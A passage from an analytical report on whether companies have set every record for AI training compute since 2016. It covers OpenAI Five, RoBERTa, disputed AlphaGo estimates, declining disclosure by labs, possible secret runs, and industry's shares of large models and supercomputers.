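OpenAI's paper gives the training compute as 770 petaflop/s-days, with a margin of 50 either way. A petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine performing 10^15 operations per second does in a day, so:

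770 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The run used nearly eight times as much compute as the published record at the end of that period, which was the 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP Facebook had used to train an image classifier on Instagram photographs.

OpenAI altered the network more than twenty times during training, each time carrying over what it had already learned, so one could argue that this was not a single run. But OpenAI later trained a second version from scratch, which Epoch AI lists at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That version would also have beaten Facebook's record if OpenAI had published it promptly.

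If records were dated by when training ended, OpenAI Five would have taken the record in April 2019, and Nvidia's Megatron-BERT and Google's T5 would probably not have set records that autumn. It would only be fair to redate every other run the same way, but few developers say when training ended, so publication dates are more practical.

OpenAI Five is awkward to classify because OpenAI's structure changed shortly before training finished. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. On 11 March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could raise money from investors but limited their returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. OpenAI Five finished training six weeks after the announcement, so by completion date it counts as a company's run, although a nonprofit controlled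 that company.

If OpenAI used compute at an even pace, it had done about 86% of the total computation, or 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, before the announcement. A nonprofit was therefore carrying out what was probably the largest training run in the world, even if it had not finished or published it.

It also came very close to a record in public. When OpenAI announced its victory over OG, it said the system had used 800 petaflop/s-days, eight times as much as the version that lost two matches at The International, the game's main tournament, in August 2018. That earlier version therefore used 100 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, just short of Facebook's record of 8.7 × 10^21.

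The gap is far too small to be meaningful. But that version was a snapshot of an unfinished run, and Epoch AI has no separate entry for it. OpenAI's other models from its nonprofit years don't come close either. The largest in the table, GPT-2 from February 2019, used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fifth of the record.

OpenAI's later records, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, all came out while the capped-profit company did the work and the nonprofit had formal control. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised again, and the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

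*Compute-intensive models* categorises each model by its organisation and labels GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo "Industry". Someone who classified OpenAI by who controlled it could instead call it a nonprofit until at least 2025. Three of the sixteen records since 2016 would then belong to a nonprofit, and the claim about industry would be false.

Industry is still the more sensible label for OpenAI. Universities and charities cannot match these runs because they lack the money, which OpenAI obtained by acting as a company. From 2019 the organisation that trained its models raised money from investors who expected a return, starting with a billion dollars from Microsoft that July, and sold access to what it built. The nonprofit's control also proved weak. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but agreed within five days to take him back, after nearly all the staff threatened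 to leave.

### RoBERTa's near miss

In the summer of 2019, Facebook and the University of Washington published RoBERTa, a language model trained with a more thorough version of the method Google had used for BERT. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version took 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 2% less than Facebook's record from the year before.

A difference of 2% is far smaller than the uncertainty. RoBERTa has 355 million parameters, and its developers trained it for 500,000 steps on batches of about 8,000 sequences, each up to 512 tokens long:

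6 × 355 million × (500,000 × 8,000 × 512) ≈ 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP

They also reported that 100,000 steps took about a day on 1,024 of Nvidia's V100 chips, so the full run would have taken around five days. A V100 has a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation:

1,024 × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 × (5 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP

The first method makes RoBERTa half the size of the existing record, and the second makes it twice the size. The geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) is 8.5 × 10^21, exactly the listed figure, which may well be a compromise between the two methods. Counting operations is usually safer when developers give the number of parameters and tokens, and it puts RoBERTa clearly below the record. But the estimate for Facebook's image classifier may also be wrong.

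XLNet, a language model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, had come fairly close a few weeks earlier, using 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 71% of the record-holder's compute. That was also slightly less than the 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP used by GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system. XLNet could therefore have held the record only if its own estimate is too low or the estimates for both earlier models are too high.

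On the listed figures, neither model set a record, but RoBERTa could easily have done so. It would have held the record for less than three months, until Megatron-BERT in September. Eight of RoBERTa's ten authors worked only at Facebook, one only at the university, and one at both. The model counts as industry under the older labelling rule and as a collaboration under the newer one. As with Titan, a record for RoBERTa would rule out the claim that companies alone set every record, but not the claim that no record was set without a company.

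### State-owned companies

An industry model can come from a company that is mostly state-owned. In March 2024 the Saudi oil company Aramco announced Metabrain, a language model for its own business. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Saudi state directly owns more than 80% of Aramco, and its sovereign wealth fund has a further stake.

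Epoch AI marks the estimate as low-precision. Aramco gave the model's size as 250 billion parameters and the training data as seven trillion "data points". Treating each data point as a token gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company did not say whether a data point was a token. Metabrain was not near the record, since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released three months earlier, had used more than four times as much compute.

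A less famous language model, Yuan 1.0, came much closer. Its developer, Inspur, is a Chinese server maker ultimately controlled by the government of Shandong province. According to Epoch AI, Yuan 1.0 took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and dates from 12 October 2021, the day after Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG and took the record. But Inspur had already presented Yuan 1.0 at the end of September. Once the figure for FLAN is corrected, Jurassic-1-Jumbo still held the record then, at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A state-controlled company may therefore have come within about 5% of the record.

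None of the companies on the record list is state-owned, and neither is Baidu. Governments hold minority stakes in some of them. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, for example, joined the funding round that xAI completed in December 2024, two months before it released Grok 3. Such stakes give governments a share of the profits but not control. So "private" describes the record-holders accurately, but not everything labeled "industry."

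### Records by number of parameters

Companies would not have held the record throughout if it were based on the number of parameters. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed nonprofit, presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model for text and images with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as GPT-3 had and slightly more than the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer, from January 2021. News reports therefore called Wu Dao 2.0 the world's largest AI model.

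Switch and M6-T were both mixture-of-experts models. Developers can make such a model much larger by adding experts, with little change in the arithmetic per token. Epoch AI lists Switch at 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's total. M6-T, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 480 chips in the same year as Switch, took 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 2% of GPT-3's total.

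BAAI never published the training compute for Wu Dao 2.0, and Epoch AI has no entry for it in the table behind the record list. It did say that the data included 2.4 terabytes of Chinese and English text. At 167 million tokens per gigabyte, that is about 400 billion tokens. To match GPT-3 in one pass through that text, the model would have needed this many active parameters per token:

3.1 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 400 billion) ≈ 130 billion

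That is about 7% of the total. By comparison, Trinity Large uses 3%, and Switch used a much smaller share. The images in Wu Dao 2.0's dataset would have added some computation, and BAAI may have gone through the text more than once, so a record is possible but unlikely, and no published evidence supports one.

Chinese researchers also tried out far larger models on a supercomputer. In 2022 a team led by Tsinghua University described BaGuaLu, a system for training mixture-of-experts models on China's newest Sunway machine. The team trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. They reported that the system could handle 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of connections in a human brain.

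These tests measured what the machine could hold in memory and how fast it could run. Filling a model with random starting values takes almost no arithmetic, however many parameters it has. Training compute builds up only as the model processes data. An hour at 10^18 FLOP per second comes to 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

At the same speed, a longer run would have matched the listed figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan in about 12 days, or PaLM's in 29. So in early 2022, at least one publicly funded computer was powerful enough for a record-setting run. No one has published a finished model from such a run, though that doesn't rule out a secret one.

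### The claim that survives

Companies probably did not make every record-setting run alone. According to the corrected figures, Titan, developed by Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, held the record from December 2021 to April 2022, unless its developers trained it on much less data than the listing's estimate. RoBERTa may be a second exception.

No university, nonprofit or government has come close to the record with a finished model of its own since 2016. Falcon-180B, which an Abu Dhabi government institute released in September 2023, used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. The unfinished OpenAI Five of August 2018 comes closest to being an exception, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit then. Its successor did not appear in public until OpenAI had set up a company.

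The evidence therefore supports at most the claim that a company has carried out or helped carry out every publicly known run that set a record for training compute since the start of 2016. This claim relies on publication dates and on counting OpenAI as a company from March 2019.

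## How reliable are the records now that labs disclose less?

The claim also depends on estimates of training compute, and the largest developers now publish much less of the information used to make those estimates. Stanford HAI reports that several of the most compute-intensive recent models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were released without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Developers also release less training code. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for only four.

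The missing figures distort the public data. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, probably because the leading labs stopped reporting them, not because models stopped growing. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that about half of notable models have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It graded nine of these estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All ten models whose estimates it graded as speculative came from those three companies, and eight of them had no numerical estimate. Training compute is therefore hardest to estimate for some of the developers most likely to set a record. Epoch AI also found 22 models that had probably used less than 10^25 FLOP but might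 have reached it.

### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer publishes no usable details, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores. In its simplest form, the S-shaped curve that it fits for each benchmark is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and k determines how steeply scores rise. Solving for x turns a score into an estimate of compute:

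x = m + (1/k) × ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

Epoch AI repeats this for every benchmark on which it has a score for the model, then takes the median of the estimates.

The method works poorly near the top of the scale, where the curve flattens. Going from 95% to 96% raises x nearly six times as much as going from 50% to 51%, so a small difference in score can imply a large difference in compute. This affects estimates for leading models, which often score near the maximum on older benchmarks.

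Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest published error was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, perhaps because DeepSeek trains unusually efficiently. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low.

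This test can only include models whose developers disclose enough to calculate the true figure. If the secretive labs train more efficiently than the others, the errors for their models will be larger.

Epoch AI also doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models do extra computation when answering a question, so their scores may relate differently to training compute. Epoch AI didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro either, because that model came out later than the models the curves are based on, and better training methods would have made the compute estimate too high. The method therefore became less useful for the newest models just as their developers were disclosing less.

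Few of the records since 2016 rely on benchmark scores to estimate compute. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate comes from benchmark scores, but it is barely higher than GPT-4's. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's comes partly from scores and partly from what is known about Google's hardware. That estimate is 2.3 times GPT-4 Turbo's, so an error only slightly larger than the average would remove Gemini Ultra from the list. The next candidates would be OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and both made by companies.

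### Why the AlphaGo figures fell

Some of the largest revisions affect old models. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues named two of DeepMind's Go programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as the first models above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20, both far too low for a record.

The likely reason is a change in what counts as training. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. DeepMind's 2017 paper on the program says that its larger version played 29 million games, with 1,600 simulations to choose each move, and updated its network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. The network had 40 blocks of two convolutional layers, each with 256 filters. Evaluating one position on a 19-by-19 board therefore took about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP, and learning from one took three times as much. The updates alone come to:

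3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

This matches the current figure. Assuming about 200 moves per game and one network evaluation per simulation, the games themselves took:

29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is nearly 500 times as much, and it fits the older figure. The current estimate therefore seems to leave out self-play.

The entry for AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi, shows the same problem. Epoch AI lists 5,064 chips for it but only 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. DeepMind used 5,000 of those chips to play games and 64 to update the network. At full speed, the 5,000 chips could have done the listed amount of computation in about four minutes.

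If a training run includes everything between the start and the finished model, self-play belongs in the total, because the program has nothing to learn from without the games. The older figures then describe AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero better than the current ones do. In the older data, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any model before it. AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much as AlphaGo Master, slightly more than GPT-3. Those figures change the list of records considerably:

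| Model | Developer | Record on current figures? | Record on older AlphaGo figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (January 2016) | DeepMind | Yes | Yes |
| GNMT (September 2016) | Google | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | DeepMind | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | DeepMind | No | Yes |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d (May 2018) | Facebook | Yes | No |
| Megatron-BERT (September 2019) | Nvidia | Yes | No |
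| T5-11B (October 2019) | Google | Yes | No |
| AlphaStar (October 2019) | DeepMind | Yes | No |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo (August 2021) | AI21 Labs | Yes | Yes |

Five records disappear and two new ones appear, all of them set by companies. DeepMind would have held the record for more than four and a half years, until AI21 Labs took it in August 2021. Some early estimates put GPT-3's training compute at about one and a half times AlphaGo Zero's, which would keep GPT-3 on this version of the list. Epoch AI now dates AlphaGo Master to October 2017, one day after AlphaGo Zero, which would remove AlphaGo Master from it.

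The older figures also weaken two possible exceptions to industry's hold on the record. By those figures, RoBERTa, which Facebook made with the University of Washington, would no longer be close to a record. OpenAI Five would not have been the world's largest run while OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, because AlphaGo Master had already used about twice as much compute as OpenAI Five's entire run.

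The two Go programs also pushed estimates of growth up in 2018, when they were among the newest large models, and down by 2022, when they were among the oldest.

### Conflicting figures for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3

Estimates for recent models vary too, even within Epoch AI's publications. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, while its table of compute trends gives 2.1 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26.

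The lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is less than a third of the higher one, possibly because it is based on benchmark scores. If a model scores poorly for its size, such an estimate will be too low. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Grok 3 was larger than GPT-4.5 on either pair of figures, and both were larger than Gemini Ultra. But the lower figure for GPT-4.5 makes it only 28% larger than Gemini Ultra, so it is less certain that GPT-4.5 would have set a record if OpenAI had released it before Grok 3. The higher figure for Grok 3 would make Grok 4 only 9% larger than Grok 3.

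### The record in late 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and it now has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, which Our World in Data reports as about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an October New York Times article that put the figure at nearly an octillion, or just under 10^27. The newspaper may have used the same estimate, so its figure is not necessarily independent confirmation.

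GPT-6 Astra appears to be the seventeenth record-holder since the start of 2016, or the fourteenth if the older AlphaGo figures are right. Its estimated training compute is 1.9 times Grok 4's, a smaller gap than the threefold error that Epoch AI allows for even its "confident" estimates. But all seven models at the top of the database come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so the record-holder would still come from industry if their order were wrong.

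The record grew about 1.7-fold a year between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, down from 4.2-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Growth may really have slowed, or the database may be missing larger runs.

Hardware was one constraint. In 2025, You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year, so such a run would have tied up around half of them for three months. At the time, You did not expect anyone to reach 10^27 FLOP in pre-training until 2027. Some people thought xAI had already done so, a claim Transformer called dubious.

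Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do, had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If it does, compute estimates based on benchmark scores would be too high for Claude models.

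One online commentator had guessed much higher, suggesting 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The commentator based this on the hardware the companies were likely to have, without any disclosed training details. If the guess were right, GPT-6 Astra would not hold the record. McCandlish's statement makes the figure for Mythos 5 less likely but does not rule it out, because "most" allows for exceptions and the report does not name the models.

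No model from Google or SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, has a higher estimate than GPT-6 Astra in the data Our World in Data describes. This is weak evidence that neither company has trained a larger model, because so many of the newest models have no estimate.

### When a better model takes a smaller run

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet it did better at many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to advances in post-training. Until around September 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made much more post-training worthwhile.

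Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. For example, if a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the newer techniques could produce equally good results with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark, and Epoch AI had little data for its estimate.

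OpenAI could have applied the post-training techniques to GPT-4.5 or trained a smaller model for longer. Either option would have required more experiments and post-training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Epoch AI concludes that the company did as much post-training on a smaller model as it could in the time available.

This saving was likely to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth would then add substantially to the run's total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about four and a half times the higher of the two estimates for GPT-4.5.

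The largest training run has not always produced the best model. Grok 4 held the record for the largest run, but according to Transformer, evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms.

It is also becoming harder to say what counts as part of a single training run, because a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. It is unclear whether the smaller model's total should then include some of the compute that went into the larger one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but few developers have been so specific.

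### What the final run leaves out

Final training runs take up only a small part of a lab's research computing. Before a final run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate data and train models they never release. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. The article also covers two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

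For the two Chinese companies, Epoch AI estimated how much chip time each model's training compute required and what that time would have cost. It assumed that chips ran at 15% to 35% of peak speed during pre-training and that an hour on one chip cost between $1.50 and $3.00. Because companies pay for research before they release the resulting models, it compared each spending period with models released a quarter later.

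The result for MiniMax depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two.

These are shares of spending, so they probably understate the final runs' share of the arithmetic, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix errors or wait between jobs. Even so, a lab can train a smaller flagship model while using more compute overall. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably did this with GPT-5, because OpenAI's projected research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

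Final-run records may therefore understate how much computing a frontier lab needs. A university with enough chips for one record-sized run still could not do the experiments that normally come before it, though it could skip some of them by copying methods that others had already tested. If companies that follow the leaders generally do this, final runs should make up a larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

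### Secret runs

Companies train models they don't release, and some of these may be larger than any public model. Rahman and colleagues acknowledged that labs might keep large models secret and said they did not know how many had gone unnoticed. But only a secret training run by a government or another noncommercial body could weaken the claim that industry trains the largest models.

It would be difficult to hide a government run as large as GPT-6 Astra's at a single site. An Nvidia H100 has a top speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation over 100 days, the run would need:

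9.4 × 10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 275,000 chips

Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images and permits. The Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. At the same ratio, 275,000 H100s would need about 430 megawatts. A site that size needs a major power supply and extensive cooling equipment, so satellite images would probably reveal it. But they would not show what the chips were computing or for whom.

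Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Colossus 2 is equivalent to 700,000 H100s, Horinger is equivalent to about 49,000 and would need roughly a year and a half for the same run. However, a developer can spread a run across several sites, although that is less efficient.

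Counting chips is a weaker check. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so 275,000 of them would be 1.6% of the total. That many could go unnoticed if estimates of sales or ownership were off by a few percent.

Chip ownership is also weak evidence of who uses the chips and for what. If a government rented time from a cloud company, the chips would still appear under the company's name. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving their models, but these figures cannot identify individual runs.

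Secret runs are even harder to rule out for earlier years, when a record required far less hardware. In early 2016, about 210 Nvidia K80 GPUs running for a month at 40% utilisation could have matched the 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP used to train AlphaGo Lee. Many governments could have afforded these GPUs and housed them in an ordinary server room.

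## What share of large models and AI hardware do companies hold?

Only about seventeen models have set records since 2016, too few to show companies' overall share of AI. In broader counts, industry's share of models ranges from about 70% to 100%, depending on which models are included. Companies also own roughly 80% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers, but the companies that own the most chips are often not the ones that train the largest models.

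### Counting models

Stanford HAI sorts each year's notable models by sector. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers the quarter of notable models that used the most compute for their time, and models with more than a billion parameters. Epoch AI's list includes only models above 10^25 FLOP, the highest threshold of the three.

| Models counted | Period | Industry alone | Academia alone | Source |
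|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2025 | 87 of 95 (92%) | 1 of 95 (1%) | Stanford HAI |
| Most compute-intensive quarter of notable models | 2022 | 81% | About 10% (early 2020s) | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Models with over a billion parameters | 2022 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 1 of 23 (4%) | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | Up to mid-2025 | 33 of 33 (100%) | 0 | Epoch AI |

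These counts rest largely on one database, Epoch AI's, so they are not independent. Besiroglu and colleagues used the 2022 version, and Stanford HAI used a copy from February 2026. A mistake in how Epoch AI chooses or labels models could affect every row.

Of the other seven notable models of 2025, five were collaborations between industry and academia and two came from other kinds of developer. Companies therefore helped develop at least 92 of the 95 models, or 97%. Universities now appear in the data mainly through such collaborations. Stanford HAI credits Tsinghua University with four notable models that year, but only one model on the list came from academia alone.

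A few companies account for much of industry's total. OpenAI contributed 19 of the notable models of 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the list. Google is well ahead over the longer period from 2014 to 2025, with 191 notable models, compared with a combined 169 from the nine universities among the top twenty developers.

Academia's decline among the largest models happened within about a decade. Besiroglu and colleagues ranked each model against others of its own time, so that the general growth in compute would not push all the older models out of the top quarter. Academic labs made about 65% of the models in that quarter in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams with only industry authors have made most of them since 2017. Collaborations have made up about 20% since 2012, compared with single digits in the early 2000s. (The shares add up to more than 100%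 because they cover different periods.)

The few large models from outside industry were also much smaller than the leading ones. Besiroglu and colleagues name ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 model of protein sequences, as the largest self-supervised model from an academically led team. Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled data, as language models do. The team had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but used less than 1% of the compute used to train industry's largest model. Chinese research organisations built a notable share of the large models from outside industry, and Besiroglu and colleagues suggest the gap between sectors may be narrower in China.

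Industry's share of billion-parameter models in 2022 looks low next to the other figures because a billion parameters was no longer large for a model. GPT-3 had 175 times as many two years earlier. In data that Sevilla and colleagues collected, industry's share of the ten largest models by parameter count had already risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, as a three-year rolling average. Parameter count is a rough measure of a training run, as mixture-of-experts models show, but measuring by compute also puts companies ahead.

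Companies' share of research papers is much smaller. In 2020, when companies were building nearly all of the largest models, 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry co-author, up from 22% in 2000.

### Do the selection rules favour companies?

Companies can more easily meet several of Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model, such as reaching a million monthly users through a product or spending more than a million dollars on training. A university team is more likely to qualify through citations or a state-of-the-art result.

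Models from 2025 also had little time to gather citations before Stanford HAI copied the data in February 2026, so that year's count depends more on use, cost and benchmark results. Some academic models from 2025 may join the list as researchers cite them, which could lower industry's 92% share. Stanford HAI warns that the list is a manual selection, not a census.

Besiroglu and colleagues corrected for part of this problem. They noticed that many models had qualified only because they were widely used or deployed in a notable setting, and that companies had developed most of these. Their examples include the image generator DALL-E, the programming model Codex and AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They dropped every model that qualified on those grounds alone and kept those that had advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were highly cited.

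They also replaced the fixed citation threshold, which favours older papers, and instead counted a model as highly cited if it ranked in roughly the top tenth of machine-learning publications from the same five-year period. Industry-only teams still made 81% of the most compute-intensive models in 2022, so wide use of companies' products cannot explain the main result.

Even the stricter rules may favour companies, because state-of-the-art results may depend on having a lot of compute. The criteria that Besiroglu and colleagues started from also did not include training cost, which Epoch AI now uses as a criterion. Nobody has published a similarly corrected share for 2025.

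A simple calculation shows how large the bias would have to be. If Epoch AI had overlooked 14 academic models from 2025, industry's share would drop to 80%:

87 ÷ (95 + 14) ≈ 0.80

The smaller omission is plausible because notability is subjective, but the share would fall to half only if the list had missed 79 models, nearly as many as it contains.

For the largest models, the problem mostly disappears, because their cost alone qualifies them.

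### The models above 10^25 FLOP

Twelve companies made all 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI, Mistral and Inflection made two each, and ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and Aramco made one each.

Aramco is the only one of the twelve that is majority state-owned, so private labs made 32 of the 33. This counts Huawei as private because the company describes itself as owned by its employees. How OpenAI is classified affects the result more. Counting it as a nonprofit would lower industry's share to 25 of 33, or 76%, without raising the share of universities or government bodies.

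Epoch AI could have missed a university or government model of this size. It exhaustively reviewed recent releases only for seven developers known to have enough hardware, all of them companies, and looked more briefly at others. But it also checked benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A university or government model would probably have appeared there if its developers had published it or its scores, though a weak or unpublished one might not have.

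The list runs only to mid-2025, but the seven largest models in Our World in Data's December 2026 figures also came from companies.

### Who owns the supercomputers?

Companies' share of the hardware has risen almost as sharply as their share of large models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had chips suited to AI training, all on one campus, and at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it began operating.

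The researchers classed a system as private if a company owned it and public if a government body or university did. They classed it as mixed if it had owners from both sectors, or if it was a private project that got more than a quarter of its funding from a government. The private share of total performance rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%, with mixed systems making up the rest.

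Public capacity did not shrink. Using the same dataset, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of public systems grew 1.8-fold a year, which comes to about 34-fold over six years. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year, or 1.5 times as fast, and that difference compounds. Starting from 40% private and 60% public:

(40 ÷ 60) × 1.5^6 ≈ 7.6

At these growth rates, companies would have 7.6 times as much capacity as the public sector after six years, or 88% of the two sectors' combined total. The shares that Pilz and colleagues report for 2025 imply a similar figure, 84%.

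Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the most powerful company-owned AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.5 to 2.9), compared with 1.9-fold for leading public systems (1.6 to 2.2). In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer chips and more than 50 times the performance. The largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

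These figures come from a dataset that Pilz and colleagues estimate covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies widely between companies, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. A single large addition could shift the totals noticeably.

The gaps in the dataset probably make the public sector look bigger than it is, because governments disclose more about their machines than companies do. Public systems make up 15% of the sample, which covers 10 to 20% of all capacity. If the sample covered both sectors equally well, the public sector's true share would also be 15%. If it included every public system in the world, that share would be only 1.5 to 3%. The true share is probably between 1.5% and 15%, unless governments have a large amount of secret capacity.

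Under the size requirement, a new university cluster counted in 2025 only if it was equivalent to at least 1% of Colossus, or about 2,000 of its chips. The 15% is therefore a share of large systems and leaves out much of the equipment that academics use every day.

Papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, give some evidence about the equipment researchers ordinarily use. Besiroglu and colleagues found that groups with industry authors reported using hardware five times as powerful as other groups did. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, but many of the rest had similar resources to academics. The gap therefore came largely from a minority of very well-equipped company teams.

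The public sector's share of hardware is larger than its share of the biggest models partly because public supercomputers do other work. The US Department of Energy designed Summit and another early leader, Sierra, for many kinds of science. Their chips count as AI hardware because they could be used to train AI models, regardless of how much they were.

### Who owns the chips?

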